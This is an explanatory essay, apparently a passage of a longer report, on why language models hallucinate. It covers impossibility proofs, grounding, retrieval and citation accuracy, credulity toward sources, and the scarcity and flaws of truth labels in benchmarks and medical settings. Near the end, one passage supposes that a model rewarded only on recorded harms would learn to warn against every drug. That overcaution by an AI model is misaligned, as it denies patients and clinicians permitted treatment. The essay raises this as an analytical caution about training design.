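In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer a proof of a much stronger claim, that no language model can avoid hallucinating, however developers train it. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, which a computer could calculate. They say a model hallucinates if it fails to give the correct answer to even one question.

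The proof uses *diagonalization*, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Take any list of models that a computer could generate, including every stage of each model's training. All existing models fit on such a list. Then number the questions as well, and choose the correct answers as follows:

- The correct answer to question 1 is something other than what model 1 answers.
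- The correct answer to question 2 is something other than what model 2 answers, and so on down the list.

Every model is now wrong about at least one question. To make every model wrong infinitely often, we make the correct answer to each question n one that none of the first n models gives. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it.

This proof is valid, but it relies on defining the truth to contradict the models. It gives no reason to think that anyone would ask the questions the models get wrong. Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples of tasks too long for a model to complete. For instance, listing every 50-letter sequence from a two-letter alphabet would take about a quadrillion lines.

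*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim using the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can answer this for every program, so a model that always answers "yes" or "no" must be wrong about infinitely many programs. But the proof requires the model to answer, and a model could avoid false answers by responding "I don't know" about the difficult programs.

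OpenAI makes the same reply to Xu and colleagues, using the example of a program with a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold. The program never hallucinates if it answers "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that can get information about the correct answers from outside its training examples, such as from a database.

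The disagreement is largely about what counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues proved that no model can learn to answer every possible question correctly. OpenAI's example proves that a program can avoid false statements if it is allowed to decline to answer. If a hallucination is a plausible falsehood stated as fact, OpenAI is right that hallucination is avoidable. But the hard part is reliably telling which questions to decline, and the example doesn't show that a model with broad knowledge can do that.

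Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, answer the impossibility claim without relying on abstention. They accept that a model will be wrong about infinitely many questions, but point out that those questions can be extremely rare. Suppose half of the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. Infinitely many possible questions are longer than 20 words, but together they make up only about one in a million of the questions asked.

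Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, a model's error rate can be as low as anyone likes. Their method memorises the answer to every question up to a certain length, so the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with that length. With only 26 letters and no spaces, there are about 141 trillion possible ten-letter strings. They don't propose the method for practical use, and they show that no other method can do much better in the worst case without further assumptions about language. Their result removes a supposed barrier to low error rates but doesn't provide a practical way to reach them.

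None of these proofs gives an error rate for the questions that a hospital would ask. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody should use language models to automate safety-critical decisions without outside aids, such as a knowledge base or human control. That may be good advice for current models, but their theorem is a weak argument for it because the theorem applies to every computer program that turns an input into an output, including the software in a pacemaker.

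## Does a truthful model need contact with the world beyond its training text?

A truthful model needs some contact with the world for facts that changed after training or that nobody published, such as which pills a patient took this morning. Text is often enough for facts that many people have written down, such as how two common drugs interact. Some linguists have raised the more basic question of whether a model that has only seen text can mean anything by its words. That is a separate question, and it matters less to a pharmacist than whether the model can find out what is true now.

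### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case for this doubt in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in place of the other.

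The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus can reply with praise, because praise followed similar news before. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that someone who sees only the words cannot work out what the words relate to, however clever they are.

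The story did not predict current chatbots well. They give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people. Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot still doesn't understand its advice. But even a chatbot that understood it perfectly would have no information about where this bear is standing or whether these sticks are rotten, and more text about bears wouldn't provide it.

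### Learning meaning from assertions

Bender and Koller also imagined a system that learns a programming language by reading programs without ever seeing one run. They recognised that the tests programmers write into their code complicate this example. A programmer writes a line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" because they expect the two sides to be equal, so the line is a clue to what the code does. Ordinary prose contains similar clues, since people mostly try to write true things. A reader of "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" can learn that two descriptions fit one animal.

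Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, analyzed how much an ideal learner could learn about meaning from clues in text. Their learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and it always gets the correct answer. It must then turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which can't make these queries, must use two representations to determine whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

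This works if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic:

1. List all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order.
2. To represent "2+6", go down the list and ask whether each string equals "2+6".
3. Stop at the first one that does, and use its position in the list as the representation.

The expression "5+3" leads to the same string and therefore the same position, while "5+4" leads to a different one. The learner doesn't need to see eight objects to learn this.

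The method fails when an expression's value depends on its context. Suppose a language has a secret number M that appears in no program. Each program contains a number n and prints whether n is less than M. The learner has to represent "n is less than M" well enough for the second program to determine, for every n, whether it is true.

Suppose M is infinite, so that the comparison is always true. The learner tries several numbers, the largest of which is 500, and gets the answer "true" every time. It would have got the same answers if M were 501, so it builds the same representation in both cases, although the correct answers differ for every n from 501 upwards. It must therefore be wrong about one of the two languages. If it tries larger numbers, the same problem arises with a larger finite M.

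The proof is valid, but it allows the learner no mistakes and sets no upper limit on the numbers. Merrill and colleagues point out that if there is a limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions. They also say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code, partly because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text.

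The result also depends on the learner having to stop asking questions and finish its representation before anyone chooses the n on which it will be judged. If the second program could ask one question of its own, it could ask about that n and would always be right. A model that answers from training alone is in the learner's position, because its training ended before the pharmacist asked anything. A model that can look things up is in a better position, which is a good theoretical reason to let a hospital's model consult the patient's record. However, a real record can be wrong, unlike the answers in the proof.

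### Do a model's words refer to anything?

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a speaker doesn't need personal contact with a thing to refer to it. They draw on a philosophical tradition that goes back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell them apart. In Kripke's account, a name passes from speaker to speaker along a chain that starts with people who met its bearer.

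Some training text was written by people who had seen elms, and some by others who repeated what they wrote. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer to things in the world. But Kripke thought that a speaker must intend to use a name as others use it, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything, so a critic can object that a model isn't a member of the community of speakers.

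If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the antibiotic's name in a model's answer refers to the actual antibiotic, and "it is safe" is a statement about a real drug. The statement can still be false, because reference makes both true and false claims about the drug possible. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, and it could be wrong about Kalai only if the name referred to him.

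By contrast, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Many meaningful words, such as "justice", don't refer to an object that anyone could point to. A model could therefore have much of the meaning of "blood thinner" if its internal states connect the term with clotting, bleeding and surgery in roughly the way that a pharmacist's thoughts do. Researchers would have to examine those states to find out whether they do, because knowing that the model learned from text isn't enough to tell.

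This would be a reason to expect good answers about stable relationships, including drug interactions that many textbooks describe. But even a fully consistent set of concepts can lead to a false answer about a particular case, such as whether a patient takes a blood thinner, because the concepts don't contain that fact.

If Bender and Koller are instead right that the model means nothing by what it produces, the pharmacist still reads a sentence that is true or false as English. If it is false and the pharmacist acts on it, the patient bleeds. The model's statements can still be truthful in the sense used here, which concerns the statement and not the model's internal state. It is harder to see how the model could be honest, that is, say what it represents as true, if its words have no meaning for it.

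### Facts that no training text holds

Someone buying a model for a hospital doesn't need to settle that philosophical dispute, because all sides can agree that a model with no information about a fact can state it correctly only by luck.

If a regulator issues a warning about an antibiotic a week after a model's training text ends, the model can't have learned it. Even a well-known fact can go out of date, as when DeepSeek was still naming Keir Starmer as prime minister two months after he had left office. Hospital records, however old, should not be in the training text at all because they are private. A patient's current state may not be in any text, for example if the patient skipped this morning's dose and told nobody.

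Records also go out of date. Suppose a patient's medicines change at random, once every 50 days on average. The chance that a medication list is out of date after t days is then 1 − e^(−t/50), or about 2% after one day, 18% after ten and 45% after thirty. A model that read a month-old list correctly would still start from false information almost half the time.

A model without access to any of this can still be truthful by abstaining or by making a conditional statement, such as "If the patient takes this blood thinner, the antibiotic is dangerous." That statement is true for every patient, and it identifies the fact the pharmacist needs to check. But the pharmacist still has to check it, and may have bought the model to save time on such checks.

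### From a question to a cited answer

*Retrieval* means finding documents after a question arrives and adding them to the text that the model reads. This gives the model indirect contact with the world. For example, it can read the weight a nurse recorded for a patient or the results a laboratory reported from a trial.

Retrieval works very well for short questions about public facts. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5's reasoning version with web search on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions with one short answer. About 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong, so little room is left to improve.

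Longer answers give a model more chances to make mistakes. Suppose the pharmacist asks whether the antibiotic is safe for the patient, and the model has to search the medical literature and cite what it finds.

1. **Query.** The model writes search terms. If it leaves out the blood thinner, or searches for evidence that the antibiotic is safe, it gets good answers to the wrong question.
2. **Search.** A search engine returns a list of documents. The important one may be missing because it is new or behind a paywall. The model may then treat finding no report of an interaction as evidence that there is none.
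3. **Selection.** The model picks a few results to open. It may choose an old leaflet over the correction, or a general encyclopedia over the study itself.
4. **Reading.** The model may see only a *snippet*, the few lines that a search engine shows under a link. A snippet can include "no serious bleeding occurred" and cut off the next sentence, which explains that the trial excluded everyone on blood thinners.
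5. **Answer.** The model combines what it has read with what it learned in training. It may fill a gap from memory, for example by adding a dose that the document doesn't give.
6. **Citation.** The model attaches a source to each claim. The source may not exist, or it may exist and be about something else.

If each of the six steps went right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all six would go right about 94% of the time. In practice, the steps aren't independent. A model that detects off-topic results can search again, but one that selects a bad source may carry out the remaining steps perfectly and still give a false answer with an accurate citation.

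A model that decides for itself when to search can also go wrong by answering from memory when it shouldn't. A side experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that this is most likely with obscure facts. They wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure facts, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries, and others about things that don't exist, such as papers with invented titles. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to give false answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure fact leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. Questions about a rarely prescribed drug could lead to false answers for the same reason, so a hospital would do better to require a search every time than to let the model decide when to search.

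### How much does search help?

The main experiment in *HalluHard* measured how search affects longer answers. It used 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Experts in each field reviewed the questions. Half of the questions about research papers come from papers with fewer than about 30 citations, so that the answers are hard to recall. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns.

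Models had to cite a source for their factual claims. An automated judge split the answers into atomic claims and searched for each cited source, opening the full text, including PDFs, when necessary. It then checked whether the reference was real and its details correct, and whether the source supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. The coding answers contained few citations, so a separate judge looked for commands that install, import or call something that doesn't exist, and counted the whole response as a hallucination if it found one.

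This measure differs from the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. It penalizes a model for a true claim with the wrong reference, but not for a false claim copied accurately from a bad source. The results therefore show how faithful models are to the sources they cite, and only indirectly how truthful they are.

| Share of claims (for coding, responses) with a hallucination | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | GPT-5.2 with search |
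|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate of any model tested. In percentage points, the benefit was largest for research papers and medical guidelines, where a correct answer depends on details of a particular document. On coding and legal questions, the effect varied by model. Search halved GPT-5.2's rate on coding, but its rate on legal questions rose slightly. Opus 4.5's rate fell by about a quarter on legal questions and rose slightly on coding. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

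On legal questions, extra reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Its rate without search fell from 46.4% with reasoning switched off to 25.7% at high effort, well below the 35.6% it got with search at its default effort. This may be because many of these questions require applying settled, widely published rules, as in a bar exam. But reasoning is not a general substitute for documents, since Opus 4.5's rate on the same questions stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort setting.

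### Real sources that don't support the claim

Search eliminated a larger share of false references than of unsupported content. On research questions, it reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a false reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. The second drop is larger in percentage points, but unsupported content was still about four times as common as false references. The contrast is clearer for GPT-5.2, where false references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

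With search, 29.6% of Opus 4.5's research claims were hallucinations. In 7.0% of claims the reference was false, and in the other 22.6%, or about three-quarters of the hallucinations, the model cited a real source that didn't support the claim. For GPT-5.2, that share was nearly nine-tenths. As with misrepresented court cases, a reader could catch these errors only by reading the source.

Fan and colleagues give an example involving SimpleQA itself. A model wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the correct paper, authors and year. But the paper stresses that the test's answers should not change over time. A reader who knew only the title could easily believe the claim.

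Part of the problem is that the models often had to write about papers they hadn't read. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links in their search results. Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT cited research papers more often, and Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why GPT had more unsupported content. If so, some of Claude's advantage came from choosing sources that are easier to read. Those sources don't always meet a pharmacist's needs, since an encyclopedia may describe the interaction correctly but leave out the dose at which it becomes dangerous.

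Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. In the three fields with citations, hallucinations tended to become more common as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the false references in a first answer turned up again later. A model generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own mistakes. Someone who spots a false reference should probably start a new conversation instead of asking a follow-up question. In coding, hallucinations tended to become less common as the conversation went on, apparently because users' questions get narrower as they work on a program.

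The automated judge also makes mistakes. Two graduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. The check covered only one field, and it suggests that the 30% could be off by a few points in either direction. An error of that size couldn't bring it down to the 1% or less that a hospital might need.

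Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are about a year old, and newer models probably do better. Without search, the average had already fallen from 64.8% for GPT-5's reasoning version to 53.8% for GPT-5.2's. Better tools for opening documents should help too, because opening documents is an ordinary engineering problem. But at Opus 4.5's rate for medical guidelines, a medication review with fifty cited claims would contain about fifteen that the pharmacist couldn't rely on without checking the source.

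### Does a model notice when a source is false?

Even if every step of retrieval works, an answer can match its source and still be false, as with the hospital record that left out the blood thinner. To avoid this, the model would have to treat retrieved text as possibly wrong or incomplete.

In *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) tested how readily models accept a text as true. They gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half deceptive, and asked whether each writer was lying. Each model judged every review under three instructions, giving 4,800 judgements.

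Under a neutral instruction, GPT-4.1 judged 94.5% of the reviews truthful and was right about 54.5% of them, which means it accepted 90 of the 100 deceptive reviews. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before it answers, also accepted 90. OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, accepted only 41 but also rejected 25 of the 100 genuine reviews. Across the main models and all three instructions, reasoning models judged 59% of reviews truthful and the others judged 71%, so reasoning seems to help on average, but not reliably.

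The wording of the instruction affected o3's judgments. When the instruction mentioned that a text might be deceptive, o3 accepted only 25 deceptive reviews and recognised almost as many genuine ones as before. It accepted 40 deceptive reviews when given the more informative instruction that exactly half of the reviews were deceptive. The warning hardly affected GPT-4.1, which still judged 93% of the reviews truthful. A hospital could reasonably warn its model that records contain errors, but it shouldn't rely on the warning.

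All of these models are old, and hotel reviews are an odd way to test whether a model can judge a source. The models had nothing to compare a review with, so they could only judge how it was written, whereas a model with search can look for a second account. More importantly, most errors in medical records are honest mistakes, so a model that detected every lie would still accept a dose of 50 milligrams that a clerk had meant to enter as 5.

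Accepting most of what one reads can be reasonable if most of it is true. Suppose a hospital's records contain 10,000 statements, 2% of them false, and models judged these statements as they judged the reviews.

| | GPT-4.1, neutral instruction | o3, with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted (of 9,800) | 9,702 | 7,252 |
| False statements accepted (of 200) | 180 | 50 |
| Share of accepted statements that are false | 1.8% | 0.7% |

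The more sceptical model reduces the share of false statements from 2% to 0.7%, which is still too high for a dangerous decision. It also discards a quarter of the true statements, possibly including an allergy that should have stopped a prescription. An operator faces the same trade-off between coverage and risk when setting a threshold for answers.

### When sources disagree

A second source helps only if it could have been right when the first was wrong. Suppose a model reads on ten websites that an antibiotic is safe to take with a blood thinner, and in one notice from the drug regulator that it is unsafe. Each website is right 80% of the time on such questions, and the regulator 99%. Before reading any of them, the model considers both answers equally likely.

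If the websites are independent, each one multiplies the odds of "safe" by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Ten of them multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the regulator's notice divides the odds by 99. The odds are then about 10,600 to 1, so the model should be 99.99% sure that the combination is safe. But if all ten websites copied the same old leaflet, they count as one source, so the odds are 4 to 99 and the chance that the combination is safe is about 4%.

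The documents can be identical in both cases. The right answer depends on who copied whom, and websites rarely show this. Dates, shared phrases, and chains of citations leading back to a single study offer some clues. A model that goes with the majority will do badly on questions where an old error has spread widely. Training that rewards a model for agreeing with its evidence wouldn't solve this, because all eleven documents are evidence.

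Even a trusted database can pass on an error. Westlaw and Lexis loaded the fake decision from *Mata*, and a model that searched either one before the text was removed could have found the decision and cited it accurately.

Sometimes the only way to settle a conflict between documents is to collect new information. If the hospital's record lists no blood thinner but a discharge letter from an outside clinic mentions one, the pharmacist can call the patient or, for some blood thinners, order a test of how fast the patient's blood clots. Slow clotting can have other causes, such as liver disease, but the test result doesn't depend on what either document says. A model could suggest the call or the test, which would often be more useful than another search.

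## Why are reliable labels for truth so scarce?

Developers must find out whether a statement is true before they can reward it, and hospitals must do the same before they can count it as correct. They can ask an expert, consult a reference document or wait for the outcome. Experts need minutes for each claim and often disagree. Reference documents contain errors. Outcomes arrive late, have many causes and don't show what would have happened if someone had chosen a different option.

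### What an expert's judgement costs

Suppose the hospital wants labels for a fifty-claim medication review. A specialist splits the review into atomic claims, looks for evidence on each one and records a verdict. A second specialist repeats the work, and the two resolve any disagreements. A developer can use the labels to test or train a model only after this is done.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators each labelled 1,952 claims from long answers, reading up to ten web pages from a prepared list for each claim. Together they spent 294 hours, or about nine minutes per claim. At that rate, labelling one medication review would take seven and a half hours. If the hospital needed 3,000 reviews to show a low error rate, the labelling would take 22,500 hours, or about eleven years of full-time work for one person.

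Finding evidence is the slow part of checking a claim. For *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), an annotator needed more than four hours to check one answer of about 400 words, and unfamiliar topics took the most effort. Annotators for *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) earned $2 for a paragraph of about 21 claims and finished it in three to five minutes, or roughly ten seconds per claim. That is enough time to compare a claim with a text that is already open, but not to find out whether two drugs interact.

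Two of those annotators gave the same label to between 74% and 85% of claims, depending on which model had written them. Raw agreement can flatter the annotators, however. If 90% of claims are true, two people who label at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The statistic κ measures agreement between graders. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), three freelancers graded a model's summaries of medical research. Grading each summary of a single document took 15 to 20 minutes, and the freelancers' work cost a little more than $3,700 in total. Their average κ was 0.59. If chance agreement was 50%, they disagreed on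 about one judgement in five.

Paying more would remove only some of this disagreement. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) distinguishes careless mistakes and unclear instructions from legitimate differences of interpretation, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". In the hospital, two careful and competent pharmacists may label the same claim differently because one reads "safe" as "unlikely to cause bleeding" and the other reads it as "worth the risk of bleeding".

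Mistaken labels also limit how low an error rate anyone can demonstrate. If 1% of the hospital's labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make about 30 errors in 3,000 cases. The hospital can recheck the apparent errors, but if it rechecks nothing else, it will never find the cases in which the model and the label are wrong in the same way.

### Reference documents and answer keys

Labels are much cheaper when an expert writes down the right answer once and a program compares every model's answer with it, because each label after the first costs almost nothing. OpenAI's SimpleQA works this way. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) explains that the benchmark's 4,326 questions avoid long answers because these can contain dozens of claims.

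The comparison can go wrong even if the reference answer is right. Suppose the reference says "not safe" and the model answers "not safe, because the antibiotic slows the breakdown of the blood thinner". The explanation is true, but the reference doesn't contain it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two rules that a grader might apply:

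- Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if the reference fails to support any of its claims.
- Under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood.

The pharmacist's answer fails under the faithfulness rule but passes under the factual-correctness rule, so a test of factual correctness that uses the faithfulness rule can report hallucinations in true answers. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person independently labelled 300 answers, and the two agreed well (κ = 0.81). Every automatic method agreed with the human labels substantially less. For most combinations of grading model and answering model, agreement improved when the researchers told the grader to apply the factual-correctness rule.

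### Audits of expert-written tests

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and rejected questions that leading models could answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer went on to human review.

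In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used a literature-search agent and outside experts to check the answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

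The exam's organisers then ran their own check and revised their paper. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, so much of the gap between the two audits comes from different ways of handling disagreement among experts. Even 15.4% is far too high for a test meant to detect rare errors.

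The rule that models had to fail each question probably made the problem worse, because a good model will usually "fail" a question whose reference answer is wrong. Suppose the 70,000 attempts were all different questions and 4% of them had wrong reference answers. If no model matched a wrong answer, all 2,800 faulty questions would be among the 13,000 that survived and make up 22% of them.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit covering the whole exam, approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. One revision that did affect scores was to a question about a method in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. If both are the same model, the acceptance rate should be exactly 1, but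 the official answer was "less than 1" because of tiny differences in how hardware does the arithmetic.

The revisions raised models' accuracy on the whole test by about 7 to 10 percentage points. On text-only questions where the question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. The faulty questions had made the model look less knowledgeable and more overconfident than it was. Some of the gain may instead come from how the test was revised. Human experts made the final decisions, but Zhai and colleagues used models to flag problems and suggest repairs, which could have biased the new answers towards models' own answers.

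*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a similar clean-up of SimpleQA. It cut the original 4,326 questions to 1,000, mostly for reasons other than errors. For example, 119 questions asked about the founding of municipalities in Colombia. When the researchers checked 1,218 remaining questions for conflicting sources, they removed 145 (12%) and corrected some others. This 12% is not an estimate of SimpleQA's overall error rate, because the researchers had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which would concentrate faulty answers in the same way as the rule used for Humanity's Last Exam.

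Agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee a good question either. For *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test of the same type, experts rejected 226 of 1,164 questions that had already passed a cross-check between crowdsourcing platforms. Faulty answers can also end up in later tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors that had been copied from older benchmarks into newer ones, sometimes into many variants of the same question.

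### Waiting for the outcome

An outcome can show that an expert or a textbook was wrong. If the pharmacist releases the antibiotic because a model's review rated it safe, the patient may or may not bleed in the following weeks. A bleed becomes a label only if a doctor records it and somebody connects it to the review.

The record may contain only a *proxy*, something easier to measure than the outcome. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of estimating patients' need for care from the cost of their care. Similarly, a hospital might measure bleeding by counting admissions for it, but this would miss patients who bled at home or went to another hospital.

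Even a perfect record would be weak evidence of whether the review was correct, because patients on blood thinners bleed for many reasons. Suppose 2% of them bleed within a month anyway, and the dangerous combination raises this to 6%. The pharmacist initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the model was wrong to answer "safe". That chance rises only to about 3% if the patient bleeds, and falls to 0.96% if the patient doesn't. Researchers would need about 370 patients who took the combination and 370 comparable patients who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in bleeding rates at the usual level of statistical significance.

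That calculation covers only one claim, and the review contains fifty. *Credit assignment* means working out which parts of a long answer deserve credit or blame for the result. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the whole answer gets one reward, which determines whether training makes every word in it more or less likely. One false claim may therefore lead to a penalty on the 49 true ones too. The unfair penalties tend to cancel out over many reviews, because false claims appear more often in bad reviews, but this takes a great many examples.

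Suppose each claim in a review has an independent 1% chance of being false. If a perfectly reliable judge said only that the review contained at least one false claim, each claim's chance of being false would rise from 1% to about 2.5%. A label on each claim would show which claims were false. A bleed is far weaker evidence than the judge's verdict, and it provides no evidence about many of the claims, such as whether the patient's thyroid dose is right.

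### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. This is called the *selective labels problem*, a name associated with a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and co-authors. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses the example of bail, where earlier decisions hide some of the outcomes that a risk-assessment program is supposed to predict, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same problem at child-abuse hotlines, where staff see what happens to a child only if they decide to investigate the call.

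*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the selective labels problem as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the decision allowed that outcome to be observed and 0 if it didn't. The data contain only Y, so they give no information about Y\* when Z is 0. The paper lists Lakkaraju and co-authors and a 2018 study by Kleinberg and co-authors among earlier work on the problem.

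Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 30 of the 600 (5%) default. A language model then reads all 1,000 applications and picks 600 people it predicts will repay. The lender had approved 500 of them and refused the other 100. Of the 500, 15 defaulted, but nobody knows how many of the 100 would have, because they never received loans.

| Of the 100 refused applicants, number who would default | Defaults among the model's 600 | Default rate |
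|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 19 | 3.2% |
| 15 | 30 | 5.0% |
| 25 | 40 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 115 | 19.2% |

The model could be twice as good as the lender or almost four times as bad, and more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range. The lender may have refused the 100 applicants for reasons that aren't in their files. On paper, they look like approved borrowers with a 4% default rate, and if they defaulted at that rate, the model would be better than the lender. But if applicants said in interviews that their employers were closing, the true rate could be 25%, and the model would be worse.

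The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. If a lender refuses everyone with a certain history, for instance, there are no approved applicants with that history to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' decision as the label where experts are consistent. That can help, but the labels then depend again on expert judgement, including any mistakes the experts share.

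A lender could check its refusals by approving a few refused applicants at random and accepting the losses, but a hospital can't give patients a drug combination it believes is dangerous just to check the warning.

When a model wrongly says a drug is safe, a patient may take it and have a bleed that exposes the error, but a patient wrongly told that the drug is unsafe never takes it, so no outcome reveals the mistake. A developer who trained a model only on recorded harms would therefore penalise false reassurance but never false warnings, and the model could increase its reward by warning against every drug.

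### When models supply the labels

Developers increasingly use models to label data because it is much cheaper than using people. *MUCH* (2025), a collection of claims in several languages, estimates that people would need about 100 hours to label its claims. OpenAI models labelled them for roughly $50.

A model can look as reliable as a person at labeling responses correct or incorrect. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), pairs of human annotators agreed on 77.6% of responses, while a model agreed with the annotators' majority verdict on 82.9%. But the model's figure comes from only 35 responses, and a majority verdict should be easier to match than one person's because it is less erratic. When the model disagreed, it almost always called a response incorrect that the annotators had called correct, and mistakes in one direction don't cancel out over many labels the way random mistakes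 tend to.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, is unusually open about how model-made labels enter a benchmark. Wahi wanted to measure how well a model could rate the quality of code on a five-point scale. Senior engineers rated 15 directories of code and settled their disagreements by discussion. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39 of the benchmark's 54 directories.

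A separate judge, tuned on the 15 directories, gave exactly the right rating for 80% of them. On all 54, it exactly matched the label for only 51.9%. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the fall to tuning on too small a sample, which is plausible. But some of those 39 labels may be wrong, in which case correct ratings from the judge were counted as errors. Only more human ratings could show how often that happened. Wahi says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

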